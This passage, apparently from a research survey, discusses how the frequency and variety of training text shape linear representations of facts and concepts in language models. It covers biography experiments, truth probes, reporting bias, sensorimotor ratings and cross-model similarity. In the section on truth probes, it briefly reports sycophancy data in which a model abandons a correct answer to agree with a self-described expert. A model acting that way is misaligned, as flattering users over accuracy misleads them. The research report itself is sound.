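Relations above the threshold usually had a good LRE after only 41 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the full training run. Some relations below the threshold had one too. The thresholds apply to the average count across a relation's pairs, so they do not show how often a model must see a particular fact. If one pair in a hundred co-occurred 100,000 times and the rest never did, the average would be 1,000.

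A model can also give correct answers about a relation without having a good LRE for it. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the LRE for that relation had a causality of only 44 percent. The stars co-occurred with their constellations about 21 times on average.

### Inferring frequencies from a model

If frequency shapes a model's representations, those representations might help estimate how often terms occurred in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to make this estimate from inputs that included faithfulness and causality. On relations left out of the forest's training, it estimated about 70 percent of object frequencies to within a factor of ten. A version that used only the language model's accuracy and log-probabilities did barely better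 than guessing.

The method transferred only partly to another model. A forest trained on OLMo estimated 65 percent of GPT-J's object counts to within a factor of ten, compared with 31 percent for always guessing the mean. A forest trained on GPT-J did so for 49 percent of OLMo's counts, compared with 41 percent for the mean. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

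When the forest was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, it estimated how often a subject and object co-occurred hardly better than guessing the mean would (68 against 67 percent). This is consistent with the correlation of 0.82, because that figure compares averages for whole relations, while the forest had to estimate counts for individual pairs. Most of those counts were close to the mean, which made guessing the mean hard to improve on.

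### Three possible explanations

Frequent pairs might have better linear maps because a model needs a minimum number of occurrences of each pair. The cause might instead be variety, since a pair that co-occurs 5,000 times probably does so in many kinds of sentence. Or the model's capacity or training might be the limit, so that a small network represents only the facts that reduce its loss the most.

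The correlation cannot separate the effect of the number of occurrences from that of the variety of their wording, because the two rise together in natural text. Merullo and colleagues did not study wording, although they speculate that it matters little, and they make no causal claims because they did not train models on altered data. The early checkpoints suggest that the length of training matters less than the number of occurrences. The gap between the two OLMo models suggests that capacity also matters, but three models are too few to establish this.

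### One biography, told in one way or several

Separating the effect of how often a fact appears from the effect of how many ways it is worded requires an artificial corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built one from biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

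Every condition used the same amount of training, enough for about 540 passes over one set of biographies. A person with five versions of their biography therefore appeared about as often as a person with one, but each of the five versions appeared only about 108 times.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One version in a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in a fixed sentence order | 41% |
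| One wording in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

All of these models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. They failed because a fixed order allows two ways to predict an employer. A model could learn that Anya Forger works for Meta, or that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. Both rules fit every training text, but only the first can answer a question that gives just the name. Shuffling the sentences sometimes puts the employer before the details the second rule needs, so that rule fails. This would explain why changing the order helped more than changing the words. It also fits an exception in the first condition, where accuracy was 33 percent on birth dates, which always came right after the name.

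Probing supports this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers on the model's last hidden layer, with a small adjustment to the input embeddings. When each person had one fixed biography, a classifier identified the employer about 2 percent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five shuffled wordings per person, accuracy was nearly 100 percent before the biography had stated any of the six facts. When the input was only a person's name, the accuracy of similar classifiers closely tracked that of the model's answers.

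The number of occurrences was constant, so it cannot explain these differences. Capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the single biographies.

Varying some people's biographies also improved accuracy for other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, and left everyone else with one biography whose sentences were in a random order. Accuracy for the others rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed. Adding books and Wikipedia articles to a more realistic version of the biographies did not have this effect. A rare fact may therefore become accessible if the corpus describes other facts of the same kind in enough ways.

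### Rewording in real pretraining

The biographies were far more repetitive than web text, and the models were small. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added 36 recent documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) to the training data. For some models they repeated the originals, and for others they used paraphrases or "auxiliary views", which retell the material as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a question with an answer. Each condition had the same total number of tokens about the documents.

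In the most realistic test, they resumed pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with its original settings. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Added text | Facts stated in the documents | Inferences from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
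| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing here, but they helped at smaller batch sizes, where each training step mixes in less unrelated text. At those sizes, repeating the originals led to overfitting after about 20 exposures, and paraphrasing delayed it. Lee and colleagues use this effect of batch size to reconcile earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit with batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing hurt factual learning with batches of 2,048.

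The auxiliary views contained the tested phrases less often than the originals, so the gain did not come from extra copies of the answers. But a textbook chapter can state inferences that the original leaves implicit, so the views may have differed in content as well as form. The benefit was small or absent in the 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size, which suggests that the effect of variety depends on capacity. These experiments measured answers and weight changes but did not test whether the new facts had linear representations.

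### Capacity, training and recall

A model can fail because it lacks the capacity to represent a solution or because training does not find one. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) separated these possibilities using very small transformers, 100 artificial facts and ten templates, which play the role of sentence types. Each fact appeared in one to nine templates. Every model eventually recalled its facts perfectly in the templates used to train it on them, but some models trained with too few templates per fact could not recall the facts in the remaining templates.

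The researchers then took the embedding and unembedding layers from a model trained on varied data and trained the remaining layers on the data with little variety. The resulting model could recall facts in new templates, so the network had enough capacity, but ordinary training had not found the solution. Transferring only one of the two layers did not restore factual recall. Variety also slowed learning, and an intermediate amount worked best when training was short.

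In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on natural text from English Wikipedia and labeled every mention of each person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the frequency or page views of either one. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages but hardly better on rarer ones, so capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle for rare facts in this size range. Frequency did not fully explain the results either, because the models learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

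Much larger models store most rare facts but often fail to retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer questions about it without that passage. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results, without step-by-step reasoning, on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages.

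| Facts | Stored | Recalled, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

Earlier studies of such long-tail facts usually attributed the errors to limited capacity. That explanation still fits smaller models. The share of facts that Gemma 3 failed to store fell from 85 percent with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent with 27 billion. For the strongest models in the study, the larger problem was recalling facts they had stored. Page views cannot show whether rare facts were hard to recall because they had few occurrences or little variety, since popular subjects have more of both. As with the biographies, the order of subject and object seems to matter more than wording. The wording of the questions had no significant effect, but asking for the subject instead of the object reduced GPT-5's recall from 82.9 to 74 percent.

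### What a linear map leaves open

A linear map shows that information is accessible, which matters for fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that a relation's linearity before fine-tuning predicted how well the model generalized afterward, even when controlling for frequency. But a linear map may not isolate the relation it is named after.

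In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. In the formula for an LRE, the term βWs depends on the country, while b is the same for every country. When both terms came from the capital relation, the LRE gave the correct capital for 12 countries. When the researchers replaced βWs with the corresponding term from the largest-city relation, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The country-specific term seems to encode several facts about the country, from which b selects one.

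The scores can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Rohweder and colleagues found that the LRE from first names to genders was more faithful than they had predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Causality is a stricter test, but it checks only whether an edit produces the intended answer. An edit that makes the model name Rome as the capital of France might also make it name Italian as the country's language, and the causality score would be the same.

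None of these measurements shows that the corpus meets the variability condition. If every formal text were technical and every informal text were non-technical, linear readouts of formality and technicality could both be perfect, even though no text in the data would separate the two. The absence of a linear map does not show that the corpus lacked variation either, because training may not have found a linear solution that the data allowed.

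## Which concepts text is likely to leave underdetermined

Some concepts are impossible to determine from any amount of text, while others only require a lot of it. For example, formality and technicality would be impossible to separate if they always varied together. If even one text in a million were formal without being technical, a large enough corpus could be sufficient to separate them.

The table sorts concepts by the condition that probably fails for each. Without measurements of how these concepts vary in a pretraining corpus, every classification is at least partly an inference.

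| Kind of concept | Example | What goes wrong | Impossible or slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that vary together | Truth and what a typical author would assert | They shift in nearly the same direction | Slow if some texts separate them | Measurements on models; the link to the corpus is inferred |
| Concepts that writers seldom state | How much an action involves the torso | The concept barely changes which words appear | Mostly slow | Measured word ratings; the cause is partly inferred |
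| Concepts hidden from the reader | A reviewer's undisclosed payment | The context does not determine the value | Impossible if no text contains a trace of it | Inferred |
| Concepts confined to small languages or communities | A distinction that one small language marks on its verbs | Too few texts, mostly of one genre | Slow, or impossible if a filter removes the texts | Inferred |

### Truth and what a typical author would assert

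Most authors write what they believe, and on everyday subjects most of what they believe is true. Suppose 10,000 statements divide as follows.

| | A typical author would assert it | A typical author would deny it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4,900 | 100 |
| False | 100 | 4,900 |

A feature that tracks only typical assertion would correctly classify 98 percent of these statements as true or false. Truth and typical assertion agree on those 9,800 statements, so only the other 200 can distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks typical assertion.

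The correlation between truth and assertion here is 0.96, so estimating their separate effects in a linear regression would take about 13 times as many statements as if the two were uncorrelated. With only one statement in each disagreement cell, it would take about 1,250 times as many. With none, the separate effects would be impossible to estimate.

Scale helps if the proportions stay the same, since ten billion statements would include 200 million disagreements between truth and typical assertion. But a disagreement is useful only if the text reveals it. People write articles debunking popular myths, whereas a false belief that every author shares may produce the same text as a true one. A learner could then discover the error only from indirect evidence, such as published measurements that contradict the belief. The disagreements may also cluster in a few subjects. If nearly all of them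 concerned astrology, a feature that tracked truth on astrology and typical assertion on every other subject would also fit the data.

Representing truth can help a model predict the next token. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. Under this mechanism, a model predicts better by representing whether a text agrees with the associations it has memorized. If a misconception is more common in the corpus than its correction, the model could therefore represent the correction as false.

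### Several features, one objective

A related ambiguity affects attempts to find truth inside a trained model without labels. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, relies on the idea that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and trains a probe (a small classifier on the model's activations) to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimizes

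(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one. The second rules out the uninformative solution in which both are one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this objective does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether a question mentions an animal, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. With ten questions, all 1,024 ways to assign the answers are optimal. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can express every such assignment or that training would find it.

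The experiments showed that training does find some of them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the unsupervised methods on movie reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews' sentiment. Many CCS probes instead identified perfectly which word had been added. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, Alice answered questions about companies incorrectly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

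Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all. In the second experiment, they could be detecting whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. Chinchilla's activations also contained both groupings, by Alice's opinion and by the review's sentiment, so its training had been enough to represent both. The ambiguity was in which grouping the probe would detect. The experiments show that consistency cannot identify truth, but they are not evidence that the corpus left truth underdetermined.

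### Truth probes where truth and expectation differ

Labels remove much of this ambiguity if the labeled examples include the disagreements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one, so chance is 0.5.

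The probes largely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on two datasets that separate truth from what the listener expects. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated the request. Under these labels, a probe that tracked only truth would score near 0 and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score near 1, so the actual score fits neither description.

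A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But the joint probe had to classify true statements as honest in the ordinary data and as lies after the request for dishonesty, so it cannot be tracking only truth. The researchers also found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across domains, so even a direction that generalizes well is not unique. Steering along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced performance.

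Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also contributes to these failures. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on the sycophancy data before post-training and 0.62 afterward.

Negated sentences are another, far more common case in which truth and word association disagree. The true sentence "Paris is in France" pairs two names that often occur together, while the equally true "Paris is not in Japan" pairs two that seldom do. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative sentences in layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly all true negated sentences false and nearly all false ones true, while probes from the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated sentences correctly. The early probes may have tracked association between words, although the result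 does not prove it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation. Ordinary text contains many negated sentences, so models seem well able to learn the distinction between truth and association from it, though slowly.

### What writers leave unsaid

People seldom mention what their readers already know. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a conversational norm against giving more information than necessary. The resulting mismatch between text and the world is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes, for example, that writers may rarely mention that grass is green, and that the news covers plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

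In the Google Books corpus, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana" (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*). These counts depend on both how common each color is and how often writers mention it, and the counts alone cannot separate the two. Suppose 90 percent of bananas are yellow and the rest green, and writers mention the color of 1 percent of the yellow ones and 20 percent of the green ones. "Yellow banana" then occurs for 0.9 percent of all bananas and "green banana" for 2 percent. The counts would be the same if 69 percent of bananas were green and writers mentioned the color of 2.9 percent of bananas, regardless of color.

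Other text can settle the question, such as a recipe instruction to wait until no green is left on the peel. Large models seem to use such indirect evidence. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested models on everyday objects with one typical color. The color that appeared most often with the object in Google Books was correct for 43.9 percent of the objects, and small models did no better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3 percent and the largest PaLM model 80.8 percent. The largest models' answers correlated more strongly with human judgments than with the Google Books counts.

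This is good evidence that scale can overcome reporting bias about color. But the test only required choosing among eleven color names for familiar objects, and an object's color is one of the easiest perceptual facts to put into words. People who must learn about color from language have similar difficulties. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes research on blind people's beliefs about animal colors, which are consistent with sighted people's language conveying those colors poorly. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the language itself lacks the information.

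### Sensory and motor ratings

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison, covering about 4,400 words, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate each word on 18 dimensions that people had rated in two earlier surveys. Seven dimensions were non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness and size, six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. Each model rated the words four times.

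For each dimension, the researchers compared the correlation between a model's ratings and one person's ratings with the correlation between two people's ratings. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's ratings were.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
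| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Individual people's ratings are noisy, so a model can pass this test without closely matching the human average. Failing is more informative, and three of the models failed on every sensory and motor dimension.

Training on images as well as text may be one reason GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved more on dimensions more closely associated with vision, and this association explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across dimensions. It explained 26 percent when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini, which also learned from images, with the text-only PaLM. But the models also differed in other ways that their developers had not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be necessary to perform this well.

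Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The first explanation would make motor features slow to learn from text, while the second might make some of them impossible to learn that way. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues accept that language alone might supply such knowledge in the limit, but consider it an inefficient way to learn.

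A model may also have information that it does not use. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties or situations associated with abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the responses into categories, including sensorimotor experience, emotion and verbal association, and checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best average correlation between a model and people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably match people more closely.

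When the models instead gave ratings on named dimensions, the best ones came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. The low score on free responses is therefore weak evidence that text lacks the information. The free responses do illustrate the difference between agreement and recovery, because the models' responses correlated much more with one another than with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and similar post-training may partly explain this.

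Later training can bring out some of the information. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. On a separate English evaluation set, the correlation between which words the model and people treated as similar rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but similarity on the motor dimensions also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

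The model probably already had much of the relevant information and learned to express it as ratings, since a few thousand ratings probably could not teach it the sensory profile of so many other words from nothing. Training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the gain depends on the task. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so the experiment does not show that all of this information came from text.

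### Why images do not remove reporting bias

Image collections usually pair pictures with captions, and caption writers also leave out the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in LAION, a web-scale collection, 0.1 percent of captions describe spatial relations, 0.1 percent negation, 0.2 percent order in time and 1.7 percent counts. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

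Models trained on LAION to match images with captions scored close to chance on spatial relations and well below chance on negation, apparently because they ignored the word "not". More data and larger models did not solve either problem. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall, which suggests that writers in those languages omit the same things.

Asking people for the missing information worked better. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators COCO's ordinary captioning instructions, 2 of 100 captions contained negation and 2 described order in time. When they asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a model on data rich in counting examples raised its counting accuracy from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent.

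Some models with undisclosed or mixed training data did far better, scoring up to 98.5 percent on spatial relations, although none exceeded 65 percent on negation. Since some models learned spatial relations almost perfectly, their absence from captions slowed learning but did not prevent it. The comparison does not show whether the higher scores came from better data, more data or a different training method.

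### What the writer does not reveal

A writer's intention may be impossible to determine even when every word is familiar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, from speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to communicate with it.

Suppose a restaurant pays for some of its reviews. If π is the share of paid reviews, the distribution of reviews is

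p(x) = π p(x | paid) + (1 − π) p(x | sincere)

If paid and sincere reviewers write in exactly the same way, the two distributions on the right are equal and π cancels. We then can't tell from the reviews who was paid or how many were, and collecting more reviews would not help. A different source might help, such as a court case that names the paid reviewers.

If paid reviewers write slightly differently from sincere ones, a corpus may reveal the general pattern but leave individual cases uncertain. Suppose 12 percent of paid reviews and 10 percent of sincere ones contain the word "amazing". Finding the word in a review then multiplies the odds that the reviewer was paid by only 1.2. A perfect language model could represent the probability that the reviewer was paid, but not whether they were. Even a fully identifiable model can therefore leave a particular writer's motive unknown.

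This classification is an inference from the mathematics. Testing it would require texts whose authors' intentions are known from another source. Many intentions leave traces in later messages, in an author's other writing or in what other people report, so those that are impossible to recover from text may be a small share.

### A formal limit on learning meaning from text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. One reply is that text contains indirect evidence of meaning. For example, a programmer who writes a test asserting that two expressions are equal usually expects the test to pass, so a reader can infer that the expressions probably have the same value.

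*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill et al., 2021) studies how much such assertions can reveal. In its framework, each expression has a value that may depend on the surrounding text. A learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle is always right, so it is more helpful than any real corpus. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must then use two representations to decide, without error, whether the expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

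The first theorem shows that assertions are enough to learn a language in which each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then uses that string's position in the order as the representation. "2+2" and "3+1" lead to the same string, so they get the same representation.

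The second theorem concerns languages in which values depend on context. Each program in the example contains a number n and checks whether n is less than M. M is the same throughout the language and may be infinite, but the learner does not know its value. The learner has to know M to tell whether the check is equivalent to "True" in every program.

Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000, and the check was true each time. M could be infinite or 1,001, and the two give different results for n = 2,000. However many questions the learner asks, a finite M just above the largest n it tried would give the same answers as an infinite one, so no learner can succeed for every possible M.

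Any two values of M give different answers for some n, so the complete set of answers would identify M. This limit therefore does not come from missing variation in the data. The theorem shows that a learner cannot be certain of M after finitely many questions. If n can be at most one million, the learner can finish in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The result also depends on requiring perfect accuracy, since they did not study learners that may occasionally be wrong.

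Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for natural languages, but state that they prove nothing about them. In their framework, values depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what a speaker is pointing at. They also argue that their second theorem would still apply even if the oracle revealed speakers' intentions. Whether a lack of perception measurably affects a model's concepts is a separate, empirical question, which *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats as open.

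### Small languages and communities

Some concepts may be rare in a corpus because few people write about them. Tuyuca, a small language of Colombia and Brazil, has verb endings that show how a speaker knows something, for example by seeing it or hearing about it from someone else. English speakers can express the same difference with "I saw" or "apparently", but usually leave it out, so a model would have to learn the finer distinctions mainly from Tuyuca text.

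Any such text would likely be a tiny part of a web corpus, and it might come mostly from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, as it does for many languages in FineWeb2. In a Bible translation, verb endings might correlate closely with whether a passage is narrative or direct speech, so a learner could confuse the source of a speaker's knowledge with the type of passage. A few hundred ordinary conversations might be enough to separate the two, whereas even a million copies of the same translation would not be.

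Text in larger languages may partly fill the gap. Turkish also marks indirect evidence on verbs, and a model could transfer what it learned from Turkish. Wu and colleagues found transfer between Dutch and English ratings, which makes this plausible, but those languages are closely related and have abundant text, and the ratings measured the same dimensions in both. The evidence for transfer to distinctions specific to a small language is much weaker.

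Communities within a large language raise the same problem. A slang term may have a special meaning on one forum whose users all share an interest and a style. A few posts by the same people elsewhere could separate the meaning from the setting. If a filter removes the forum or the language entirely, a model can learn the distinction from the corpus only if another text, such as a grammar or a glossary, describes it.

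## Testing whether separately trained models agree

If two models make the same predictions and meet the diversity condition, a single matrix should map the first model's embeddings onto the second's. Researchers can test this by estimating the matrix from some contexts and checking whether it also works on others.

### Fitting the map

A researcher runs both models on the same contexts, fits a linear map from the first model's embeddings to the second's by least squares on half of the contexts, and uses it to predict the second model's embeddings on the other half. If the two models are linearly equivalent, the held-out error is zero apart from rounding. The halves should come from different documents, because neighboring positions in one document have similar embeddings.

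A stricter check is to compute the matrix from the unembeddings instead of fitting it, then see whether it maps one model's embeddings onto the other's.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a common alternative to the held-out error. It takes a weighted sum of each model's coordinates, with weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations. This mean counts every direction equally, whereas the held-out error mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. Two models that agree on the high-variance directions but differ on many low-variance ones can therefore have a small error and a low mean correlation.

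A baseline is essential when comparing high-dimensional representations, because even unrelated ones can have high canonical correlations. Suppose two unrelated representations each have 768 dimensions, and we compare them on 1,000 contexts without holding any out. After centering, each spans 768 of the 999 available dimensions, so the two spans overlap in at least 537. At least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1.

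In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for such effects by shuffling. They pair each input's representation in one model with a random input's representation in the other, recompute the score many times, and use a high percentile of the results as a threshold, τ. If the maximum score is 1, a raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Researchers who search all pairs of layers for the best match have to repeat the search on the shuffled data, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

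Shuffling only rules out agreement by chance. Two networks could also agree partly because both retain the identity of the latest token. Untrained networks can retain it too, so they make a useful second baseline.

### The first tests

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem in three settings. The first was a simulation with two-dimensional representations and 18 classes, in which the networks could reproduce the true labeling rule exactly. The mean canonical correlation between two runs reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

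In the second experiment, networks learned 64-dimensional representations by matching the top part of a small photograph with the bottom part. Linear similarity between runs increased during training. It was also higher with more data and rose as the researchers widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units.

For language, they compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They first reduced each representation to between 16 and 768 directions of greatest variance, to remove noisy dimensions that can produce spurious correlations. The last layer was much more similar across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but the test is loose because the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The last layer is also closest to the shared task, so any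 two models that predict somewhat alike would probably be most similar there.

### How similar are the predictions of two runs?

The theorem assumes that the models make equal predictions, so a fair test should measure how far their predictions differ. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

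They measured how often two versions chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then settled at about 0.5. This final agreement is modest, but κ may understate the models' similarity because a tiny difference in probability can flip a multiple-choice answer. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors for seven tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across seeds. This shows that the runs contain similar information, but not that one linear map relates them.

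Comparing whole probability distributions is more direct. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A common shortcut is to correlate the probabilities that two models give to the tokens that actually occur, and the paper explains why this fails. Two untrained networks both predict nearly uniform distributions, so their predictions are almost equal, but the correlation is near zero because their small deviations from uniform are random.

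The divergence can also reveal failed runs. Two of the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs had sudden spikes in their loss, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that they were much further from the other runs than those runs were from one another. If a linear map between one of these two runs and a normal run fitted badly, the likely cause would be the failed training run.

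### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

Even a very small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that a linear map exists between their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves this by rearranging the tokens in the representation space.

A small version has four tokens, a, b, c and d, whose unembeddings have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each context favors one token, and its embedding has length 1 and points the same way as that token. A second model swaps b and c, so that c points north and b points west, and the embeddings of the contexts that favor them move too. Both models give the favored token the same probability:

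exp(ρ) / (exp(ρ) + 2 + exp(−ρ))

This is about 0.91 when ρ is 3 and 0.9999 when ρ is 10. The models disagree only about which of the other tokens is least likely. As ρ rises from 3 to 10, the KL divergence between them falls from 0.13 to 0.0005.

The embeddings do not change with ρ. The embeddings of a and c are at opposite corners of a square in the first model and at neighboring corners in the second. A linear map keeps opposite corners opposite, even with a shift added, so no such map relates the two models. A linear map can still match one of the two directions, which gives a mean canonical correlation of 0.5.

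The paper's own simulation has almost no linear similarity at all.

| Length of the unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is possible because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability, whereas the proof of linear identifiability gives equal weight to the log odds of every token. When ρ is 10, the log odds of token b against the favored token a are −10 in one model and −20 in the other. Both models give b a probability close to zero, so the difference hardly affects the divergence, but it does affect where the embedding must lie.

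This problem may arise in language because often only a few next tokens are plausible. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability is on "America". The relative odds of "purple" and "seventeen" in that context have almost no effect on the training loss, but they help determine the embedding.

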